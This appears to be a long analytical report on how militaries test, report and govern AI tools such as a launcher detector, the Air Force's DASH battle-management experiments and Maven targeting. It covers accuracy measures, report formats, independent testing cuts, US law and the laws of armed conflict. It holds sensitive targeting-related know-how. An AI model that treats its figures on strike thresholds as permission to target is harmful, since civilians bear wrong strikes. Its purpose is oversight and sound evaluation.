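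Finally, the agency asks the section heads and the commander, separately and without notes, to state the model's limits. It might ask where the detector fails, what share of its alerts are right and what a red symbol on the map means. The commander is furthest from the model and may know least. Hillner, in *Commander and Staff Guide to Data Literacy*, a US Army publication, expects officers in a corps fires section, which plans strikes, to have "a cursory understanding" of systems such as Maven. He expects a general to receive products from a staff that understands data. That works only if those products show the model's limits, which the red symbol did not.

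### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force came close to this design in 2025 with three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams spent about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

| | Task | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permissible against something the crew has found | People with tools decided seven times faster | Tools gave three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with people's |
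| DASH 2, July | Match a weapon to a target | Tools took under ten seconds | Accuracy on par with people's, but some options unworkable |
| DASH 3, September | Plan a course of action | Tools took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's options valid, against 48% of people's |

The fullest account of the method is of DASH 1, in the official news article *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). It reports that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. If "on par" means that the tools had the same error rate as people, three times as many valid solutions came with about three times as many invalid ones.

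Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to check those for one problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer might look only at the top few, in which case the judges should score those.

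Some of the options were wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind DASH, gave the example of a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a cloudy day, The War Zone reports in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley says one change to a tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid options from 70 to over 90 per cent. The change is promising, but the higher figure is a projection, so the tool's test result is still 70 per cent.

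Even the tools' speed advantage in DASH 2 depends on how it is measured. Claude said that people took 16 minutes to produce three options and the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten, so the tools finished about 120 times sooner. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the number of options produced per unit of time and got 400 times faster. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying 16 times. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the options.

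The three experiments set different tasks, and the people in DASH 3 had an unusually hard one, so the move from parity to 97 against 48 per cent does not measure half a year's progress in AI. Ohlund told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training. They had an hour for problems involving several services, after reading about 20 pages of new material. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced staff on familiar work might do much better than 48 per cent.

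The best tool's developers had also helped it by cleaning up all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. A fairer comparison would give the staff the prepared material too. The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force published no scores for the others. Some of that tool's lead may be luck, as it may be for the best of 20 versions of a detector.

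DASH 3 also does not show that developers had fixed the fault Claude described. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation did not fully include weather, and that staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan without hallucinations can still assign a weapon that is unsuited to cloud.

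The published accounts don't name the judges or say whether they knew which options came from software. Breaking Defense writes only that the Air Force evaluated the options. A call for companies to join the course-of-action experiment, reposted by BidNet Direct, listed missed decisions, speed, errors and the operator's confidence in the result as measures. The public figures for DASH 3 cover speed and validity for people and tools separately, but include no validity score for people using the tools, which is the number a headquarters most needs. One participant said some of the tools' outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so people may well have improved them.

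Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. A follow-on experiment in May 2026 combined several tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing but early trends again showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later experiment that collected data on operators' workload but also has no public validity figures.

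### Smaller targeting staffs with Maven

The most repeated claim about staffs and AI is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, working with Maven, could match the output of a cell that had used some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The claim appears in CSET's report on the corps. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College monograph, cites it as evidence that AI redistributes mental work within a headquarters.

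The claim gives the number of people needed for a volume of work but not the share of targets the staff identified correctly. The corps was also comparing exercises with a war two decades earlier, so better networks, sensors and databases probably account for some of the difference. People outside the cell, including those who label images and maintain the software, may do work that the 2,000 once did themselves.

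The corps also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people share the work and each decision needs only one of them, that allows 72 seconds per decision. At that pace nobody could look for the doubts that disappeared from the 02:10 detection. A staff test could give the small cell and a larger one the same planted errors to check whether the small cell performs as well.

### Combinations compared with the better of the two alone

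*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combination would beat about 41 per cent of the results from the better one alone. The invented staff shows the same pattern, since its grade of 6.8 with the model is above the staff's 6.1 alone and below the model's 7.2 alone.

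The results varied with whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination tended to beat both. In identifying birds in photographs, for example, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Where the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

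Combinations of people and models showed performance losses in tasks where people had to choose an answer, and did better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, too few to establish a gain. A staff does both kinds of work, so the headquarters should expect different results for judging alerts and for drafting plans. Most of the experiments tested individuals, so they did not test whether doubts get lost when one person hands work to another.

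Newer studies with language models partly confirm this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the researchers wrote its prompts, while the doctors who used it had to write their own.

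Other work shows that results depend on how people combine their judgments with a model's. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, merged diagnoses that doctors and several language models had made separately. The mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. A headquarters could copy this by having an officer write down an assessment before seeing the model's, and keeping both until someone compares them.

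*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the Maven claim because it measured quality as well as staffing. Among 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The experiment did not test the AI alone, and a weak product idea does far less harm than a wrong target.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

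In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, doubts that commanders can use accuracy to decide whether to trust a plan. Someone can eventually check whether a vehicle was a launcher, but he argues that a failed plan may still have been the best one available and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious pattern. He also cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. He therefore proposes testing reliability and also assessing how well the people, models, data and procedures together fit their environment.

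**Representational fit** is how well the arrangement detects relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without using excessive resources. Pfaff's metrics include the right level of detail, the detection of anomalies, the display of uncertainty, the power the system needs, and the radio signals it sends, which an enemy can detect. The 02:10 detection does badly on this criterion because the display of uncertainty failed from 02:30, although the detection's position was preserved all the way to the map. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which would again treat a missed launcher and a false alarm as equally serious.

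**Inferential fit** concerns the explanations that people and machines produce from incomplete evidence. The staff lists rival explanations and scores how well each accounts for the evidence, agrees with what the staff already knows, reflects current conditions and supports a decision. The vehicle by the wood could be a launcher, a crane truck or a decoy. Fresh tracks would fit all three, while a missing support convoy might count against a launcher. The staff in the example never made such a list because it had already accepted the database entry. If it had still treated the vehicle's identity as uncertain, the evidence might have justified a second flight but not a strike.

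**Output and adaptive fit** is the quality of the resulting decisions and the staff's ability to learn from them. Pfaff asks whether a decision was appropriate, correct and timely, whether feedback changes the system's picture, and whether the staff reconsiders its options and goals. If a second flight shows that the alert was for a crane truck, the red symbol should disappear from the map, the target list and the next summary, and the next shift should hear about the error. Pfaff would have the staff score all the measures in every decision cycle and track the trend.

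His distinction between identifying vehicles and planning is sound, but testers can still check much of a plan. They don't need to know the enemy's intentions to check that an aircraft has enough fuel, or that the plan doesn't rely on a heat-seeking weapon in cloud, where it works poorly. Fit is most useful for the parts they can't check this way, such as a judgement about why the vehicle is there.

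Pfaff sets no pass marks for these measures, and no trial of them appears to be public. Nobody has shown that two officers would give the same staff similar scores, or that a staff with high scores makes better decisions. He also wants to measure "cognitive resonance", other researchers' term for how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A model that agreed with the commander's mistakes could score very well on this measure. Observers in the 12-staff test could test whether the measures work by scoring each staff for fit before seeing the blind judges' grades or the count of planted errors caught, then checking whether the scores predicted either.

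## Reporting the results to the commander

The test agency now has scores from 1,000 images and 48 flights, and results from analysts and staffs, but the commander may have only ten minutes to read about them. Whoever writes the summary can easily leave out the testers' doubts, as the watch officer left out the analyst's.

The left-hand column below lists what a test report should state. The right-hand column is an invented specimen for the launcher detector.

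| The report should state | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Launcher detector 2.4, alert threshold 0.6 |
| Task | Choosing which images an analyst opens; an alert alone never sends an aircraft |
| Conditions covered | Daylight, one type of camera, desert and woodland, clear and hazy, with and without jamming; snow in test images only |
| Conditions not covered | Night, other cameras, live flights over snow; too few launchers under nets to score |
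| Results by condition | Launchers found in test images: clear desert 288 of 300, haze 90 of 100, woodland 48 of 60, snow 24 of 40 (failed). Overall 90%, probably between 84 and 96% (failed: the lower end had to reach 85%). False alarms on 25 of 500 empty images. Live missions: 45 of 48 succeeded, so the true rate is probably at least 87% |
| What to expect | If 100 of a night's 10,000 images show a launcher: about 585 alerts, 90 of them right, and ten launchers missed |
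| Current practice | Analysts without the detector find about 27 of every 100 launchers, because they have time to open only a third of the images |
| Known failures and warning signs | Snow on the ground: misses two launchers in five, while its confidence stays near 94%. Frozen data link: the same hillside keeps appearing. Wrong camera clock: positions 80 metres out, with no sign on the screen |
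| Users and staff | Of 30 wrong alerts, one analyst accepted 27 and another six. Analysts noticed nine of 12 planted faults. The watch database drops their doubts, so a symbol on the map may stand for an even chance |
| Who ran each test | The test agency ran all of them; the report uses none of the contractor's scores |
| When the report lapses | 30 April, or as soon as anyone changes the model, threshold, camera, data link or theatre |

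A salesman's summary that "the model is 90% accurate" would mislead the commander. The detector's recall is 90 per cent, while its accuracy on the same images was 92.5 per cent. The commander would probably expect 90 in 100 alerts to be correct, but in the search area only about 15 in 100 are. The summary also leaves out the failure in snow, the analyst who accepted nearly every wrong alert, and the fact that the staff will find fewer than 90 per cent of the launchers because analysts reject some correct alerts.

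The 90 per cent figure can mislead in the other direction. A commander who thinks it is too low for a military system might refuse the detector without learning how few launchers the analysts find on their own.

The specimen separates conditions in which the detector failed, such as snow, from conditions in which nobody tested it, such as night. Readers easily mistake a missing result for a pass, so the report has to list what wasn't tested. It also has to identify failures that give no warning. For example, a clock error doesn't show on the screen, so an analyst can only check for it by comparing the reported position of a known landmark with its true position.

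### Existing kinds of report

American operational testers normally report whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable. DOD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), a companion to the manual on AI, sets out what these findings cover. Effectiveness concerns the mission. Suitability includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, users' workload and their trust in the system. Survivability is how well the system withstands attacks, including attacks on its AI components, and how quickly it recovers. For weapons, testers also report on lethality.

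These findings cover far more than a model's score, but they are meant to inform decisions about fielding and full-rate production. A detector could be "effective" across a realistic mix of missions and still be a poor choice for a month of operations in snow. Trust is assessed under suitability, so a commander who read only the effectiveness finding could miss it.

The same manual requires a planning table called an integrated decision support key, which links each acquisition decision to the measures the system must meet and the data needed to check them. A headquarters could make a similar table for its own decisions. For example, it would link the decision to use the detector in haze to the 90 of 100 launchers found in hazy images and to the 24 hazy flights.

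When US forces want equipment before full testing is complete, testers can write a shorter capabilities and limitations report. It describes what the system has done so far and where it has fallen short, usually without judging whether the system is effective. This is close to what a commander needs, but the report is typically based on few trials, so its list of limitations may be short only because nobody looked for more. After six flights over clear desert, for example, a report on the launcher detector might not mention snow.

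Commercial developers often write a model card to accompany a model, a short document that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It describes the model's intended uses, training and test data, and known limits, and breaks down its results by group or condition. Because the card covers the model rather than the system, it doesn't show a headquarters how the data link or the analysts affect the result. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation, which are the most useful, were among those least often filled in.

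An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough to use. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose one for the Pentagon, where several of them work. Its main claim is that, within a defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. For the launcher detector, that claim might break down into smaller ones: that the model finds enough launchers in haze, that analysts catch most of its false alarms, and that a frozen data link does no harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Analysts missed three of the 12 planted faults, so the claim about the data link would look weak.

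This layout shows which test each conclusion depends on, and it can also expose problems that no group of specialists checks for. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both might approve a robot that a doctored image could send in a dangerous direction. Kapusta and colleagues also insist that assurance depends on continued checks after fielding.

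The weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it set out to show that a claim is true. Britain's armed forces learned this from the loss of a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, had drawn up a safety case for the type a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years' service was "safe anyway". The inquiry also criticised QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, for failing to do that job properly. An assurance case therefore needs a reader whose task is to look for claims that fail. A commander would also need a one-page version, because a full case can run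 to hundreds of pages.

### How readers misread probabilities

Even a complete report can mislead if people interpret its words differently. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what likelihood they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

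Official definitions of phrases such as "likely" only partly prevent misunderstanding. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested phrases from international climate reports on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the writers intended, underestimating the probability meant by "very likely" and overestimating that meant by "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their readings closer to the official meaning. Staff in a coalition headquarters may also use different definitions, since "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent on the US intelligence agencies' scale and 55 to 75 per cent on the British one.

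Numbers are less vague, but readers may not know what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer, and many in the European cities thought it would rain for 30 per cent of the day or over 30 per cent of the area. A figure of "90 per cent" is just as ambiguous, since it could be a percentage of launchers, alerts, images or missions.

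Readers also struggle to combine percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out, in four problems, how likely a disease was after a positive test. The doctors were right about 10 per cent of the time when the figures were probabilities and 46 per cent when they were counts of patients. This is why the specimen uses counts (585 alerts, of which 90 are right). Even with counts, more than half the doctors' answers were wrong, so testers should do the calculation themselves rather than leave it to the commander.

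Some officers worry that exact figures will make a commander overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on national security professionals, who read about possible operations with the chances given either in words or in numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. The study used survey questions rather than real operations, but its results support giving the commander numbers that come from tests and labelling an officer's own estimate of "85 per cent" as a guess.

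The agency can easily check the wording by giving a draft to a few officers who took no part in the tests. If they can't tell from it how many of a night's alerts will probably be right, the agency should rewrite the draft.

### Who produced the evidence

The line naming who ran each test matters because different testers can get very different results from the same model. In one civilian case, Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. They measured how likely the model was to give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where guessing at random would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers measured 63 per cent. At the alert setting they studied,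 the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap. A supplier can therefore report a figure honestly even though it is a poor guide for a particular customer. A comparison is useful when both tests use the same version of the model, the same task and the same definition of success.

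Contractors usually know the model best and can afford the most trials, but they are also trying to sell it. A government test isn't necessarily independent either, because a programme office is responsible for cost and schedule and so has a stake in a good result. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that weapons programmes regularly make optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in tests, and that problems found in testing then raise costs and cause delays. A unit that uses the system can also want it to do well. The figures for Maven's small targeting cell, for example, came from the corps that had developed the system through its own exercises.

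Independent testers have less reason to want a pass, but they may have fewer trials or less access to the model. The report to the commander should therefore state who ran the test, who chose the test data, who scored the answers and whether the developer had seen the data. A contractor's score that the test agency has reproduced on unseen images deserves much more weight than one nobody has checked.

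### Independent testing in the United States in 2026

The Pentagon's independent testing office has much less capacity than in early 2025. Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 that May and ended its contractor support within a week, according to Military Times. It had recovered to 45 posts by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but that still left nearly four per civilian post, up from about two. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route for prototypes and early fielding.

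GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, describes the effects of the cuts. The officers who assess individual programmes said they had received more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers also said the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, which a commander couldn't learn about from a report.

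GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. The figures cover all weapon systems, not only those with AI. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office set up new teams for cyber and space but lost its directorate for policy and emerging technologies.

In his order, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal, ready and efficient. The department offered only technical comments on GAO's draft. By June the office had begun analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

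A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 14 October. It covers responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI trustworthy and lawful. A division in the Pentagon's AI office supports this work across the department. Its job includes building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, though it doesn't replace the test agencies. Military Times reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April.

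GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including target recognition and surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives some of the answers:

- Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said that the project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles.
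- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first answer is less alarming than it sounds, because a team that has looked for risks should have found some. The third is more worrying, because if nobody monitors a model, the headquarters may not notice that conditions have changed and the model's test report no longer applies. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if the ten projects had been a random sample of those uses, three in ten would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

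GAO recommended that the AI office address the division's staffing needs and give a charter to the council that coordinates this work, because the council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising. KJZZ reports that the department had made neither change by 22 October, though this was only eight days after publication. NPR asked for a timetable and received no answer. Hegseth had argued in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

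### The 2026 defence authorization act

The annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess its models in a consistent way. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team from across the department, headed by its chief AI officer |
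| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on AI applications |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system with it |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, requirements for documenting how a model was developed, and time periods for validating it. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. If it does this well, two headquarters could compare reports on the same model, and each report would have an expiry date. The law's list doesn't include tests of operators or staffs, though the team may add whatever it considers appropriate.

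The law also does not name the operational testing office as a member of the team. The team includes the officials responsible for AI, information technology, research and buying weapons, and the Secretary can add others. The team's head also leads the department's adoption of AI. Without the testing office, most of the people writing the standards would have programmes that must meet them.

Only the first deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced publicly that the team exists. It must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, but the briefings need not be public. Section 1512 of the same act called for a report on AI security threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The act also created a committee on more advanced future AI, whose report is due by 31 January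 2027 (Harper, 2025).

The 2028 assessments will miss many smaller systems because they cover only major AI systems. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but the launcher detector has perhaps 40 analysts at one headquarters and falls short, even though its mistakes could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

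## Deciding whether to use, restrict or refuse the model

The new law's assessments don't cover the launcher detector because it is too small, so the commander has to decide whether to use, restrict or refuse it from the test agency's report. The detector failed two of its pass marks, but if the commander refuses it, the analysts will be left with their unaided rate of only about 27 of every 100 launchers found.

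The commander has five options, and can choose different ones for different tasks.

| Option | Launcher detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Night images, on which nobody has tested it | Questions about amended orders, which it always got wrong |
| Use for low-stakes tasks | Sorting last year's images for a training course | Formatting a routine message |
| Use with a required check | An analyst opens each flagged image before anyone acts on it | An officer compares each summary with the original report |
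| Use only in named conditions | Daylight, over desert and woodland | Questions that a single document can answer |
| Use fully | Alerts go straight to the targeting section | Summaries go to the commander without a check |

In the invented case, the commander combines a required check with named conditions. Analysts open every flagged image taken in daylight over desert or woodland, and forward only the alerts they accept. The detector flags about 90 of every 100 launchers. If analysts accept correct alerts as often as operators A and B did, they would forward between 77 and 85 of every 100 launchers, about three times as many as they find now.

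The check is of little use if the analysts are like operator A, who accepted nearly every wrong alert. The order should limit the job to analysts who have shown they can reject wrong alerts, and allow them the ten hours a night the work takes.

The decision is harder for snow, where the detector found only 60 per cent of launchers, though that may still be better than 27 per cent. The commander could let analysts use alerts in snow but forbid them to assume that an image without an alert is empty. If opening any image takes a minute, checking the alerts would take about ten of the cell's 55 working hours a night, and the analysts could spend the rest on images the detector had not flagged. This assumes that the false-alarm rate in snow is no higher than elsewhere, which the agency would need to check. The screen should also hide the confidence figure, which is too high in snow.

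Where possible, software should enforce the restrictions, because a tired watch officer may forget an order issued a month earlier. For example, it could keep night images from reaching the detector.

### When acting on a detection pays

A simple rule can help to choose between these options. Let *p* be the probability that a detection is correct, C(false) the cost of acting on a false one and C(missed) the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false), and ignoring the detection has an expected cost of *p* × C(missed). Acting is cheaper when

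p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed))

Pauker and Kassirer derived the same kind of rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis was uncertain.

If the headquarters judges that missing a launcher is 20 times as bad as wasting an analyst's check, an alert is worth checking when its chance of being right is above 1 / 21, or about 5 per cent. About 15 per cent of the detector's alerts in the search area are right, so each one is worth an analyst's check. Checking all 585 alerts would waste 495 checks, while ignoring them all would miss 90 launchers, a loss equal to 1,800 wasted checks.

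The targeting section then asks whether alerts could go directly onto the list of targets nominated for a strike. If a wrong nomination counts 50 times as much as a missed target, at least 50 / 51 of the alerts, or 98 per cent, would have to be correct. Only 15 per cent of the detector's alerts are correct, which is far too low.

The officers don't have to agree on exactly 20 or 50, because checking the alerts is worthwhile as long as a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wasted check. Nominating them as targets without checking would be worthwhile only if a wrong strike were less than a fifth as bad as a missed target, a judgment officers are unlikely to defend.

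Further checks can raise the probability that a detection is a real launcher. After operator B's check, it is 44 per cent. If missing a launcher is three times as bad as wasting a reconnaissance flight, the threshold for sending a drone to look again is 25 per cent, so the flight is worthwhile. Suppose the second look confirms 90 per cent of real launchers and 1 per cent of false ones. A detection that passes both checks then has nearly a 99 per cent chance of being right, just above the threshold for nomination. If operator A had made the first check, the figure would be about 94 per cent, which is below the threshold.

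That calculation assumes that the detector, the analyst and the drone make unrelated mistakes. A good decoy could fool all three.

### What the ratios cannot settle

The rule works best when both kinds of error harm the same people, as when the cell weighs its own wasted minutes against its missed launchers. The people most likely to die in a wrong strike had no say in choosing the number 50. The headquarters may reasonably use the ratio to rule out a bad practice, but not to show that a strike is permissible.

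An average can also obscure the cases that matter most. The same average precision of 15 per cent may be reported for alerts in open desert and alerts beside a school, although the consequences of an error are very different. Even a process with 98 per cent precision would put 20 wrong targets on a list of 1,000. If those errors share a cause, such as an outdated map, they may all involve buildings that have changed from military to civilian use.

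The law of armed conflict also sets no percentage above which a commander may attack. It imposes duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and these duties apply regardless of how the harms compare.

### Legal duties

The main treaty text, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. If they are in doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules also require feasible precautions.

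An alert can contribute to verification but doesn't replace the duty to verify. If a drone could take a second look before the launcher moves, a commander who skipped the flight because the screen showed 95 per cent would struggle to argue that they had done everything feasible. The same duty can favour using a model. If the headquarters has a tested tool that spots civilians near a target, leaving it off might be a failure to take a feasible precaution.

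The protocol also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether using them would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own policy. The reviewing lawyers need test results because they have to know how a weapon behaves to judge whether a force can direct it at a particular target. A favourable review isn't approval for any particular attack, so the commander still has to take precautions in each one.

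It is less clear when software needs such a review. A detector that only chooses which images an analyst opens is probably not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If lawyers accepted that view, linking the launcher detector to the target list could bring the detector under rules that do not apply to it today.

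The current American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and the weapons must go through realistic testing. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit particular weapons but sets requirements for building and using them.

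In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, relaying the Washington Post, reported in late September in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* that the new version was not yet public, and none appears to have come out since. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means is a basic gap in the debate.

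International rules are also unsettled. According to Segye Ilbo, anonymous sources told the Post that American and Russian diplomats led late changes to a draft text at UN talks in September. The changes removed requirements that AI weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The talks might eventually lead to a treaty but have not yet done so, so the deletions do not change existing legal duties.

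### Who may accept the risk

A commander can normally accept risks to the command's own work, such as wasted analyst hours or a missed launcher. Other risks need a decision from someone more senior. DoD ManTech explains that, under the American directive, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it falls under a specific exemption. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The commander of the invented headquarters could not alone approve connecting the detector to a drone that attacks without anyone choosing the target.

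Officials can waive some of the Pentagon's own test requirements, but nobody in the chain of command can waive the law of armed conflict. Waiving a test doesn't improve the model's performance, such as a detector's accuracy in snow, so the report to the commander should list each waiver with the tests it cancelled.

Some of the Pentagon's principles were never binding, so a commander can't assume that a project team followed them. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of responsible AI, pointed out that the department's tenets come from a memo, not an instruction, KJZZ reports.

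Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, not just weapons, so it would cover a detector that only sorts images. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation and refers riskier projects to higher levels for approval. This makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk, but commanders still need a test to find out how well a model will work on next month's images.

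### Relying on a tool whose error rate is unknown

Some officers would say that a commander may rely on a tool without knowing how often it is wrong, because commanders have always done so. They would argue that nobody measures the recall of a new scout or the precision of an informant, and that a headquarters waiting for such figures would never act.

This argument has some merit, but a commander can question a scout but not a model. A scout's mistakes also affect only a few reports, whereas one model may process every image in the theatre and make the same mistake on all of them.

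Janssens and Middeldorp argue that a model's accuracy matters less than whether the accuracy figure is trustworthy. They say a commander can't review a model's outputs in real time, and so must be able to trust them blindly. They make the government or coalition that buys the model responsible for demanding a trustworthy figure. This is fair to commanders, who can't inspect a supplier's training data during an operation. But the level of accuracy matters too, since a precision of 15 per cent, even if well tested, is good enough for choosing images but far too low for choosing targets. Blind trust would also defeat the purpose of teaching operators when to reject an alert.

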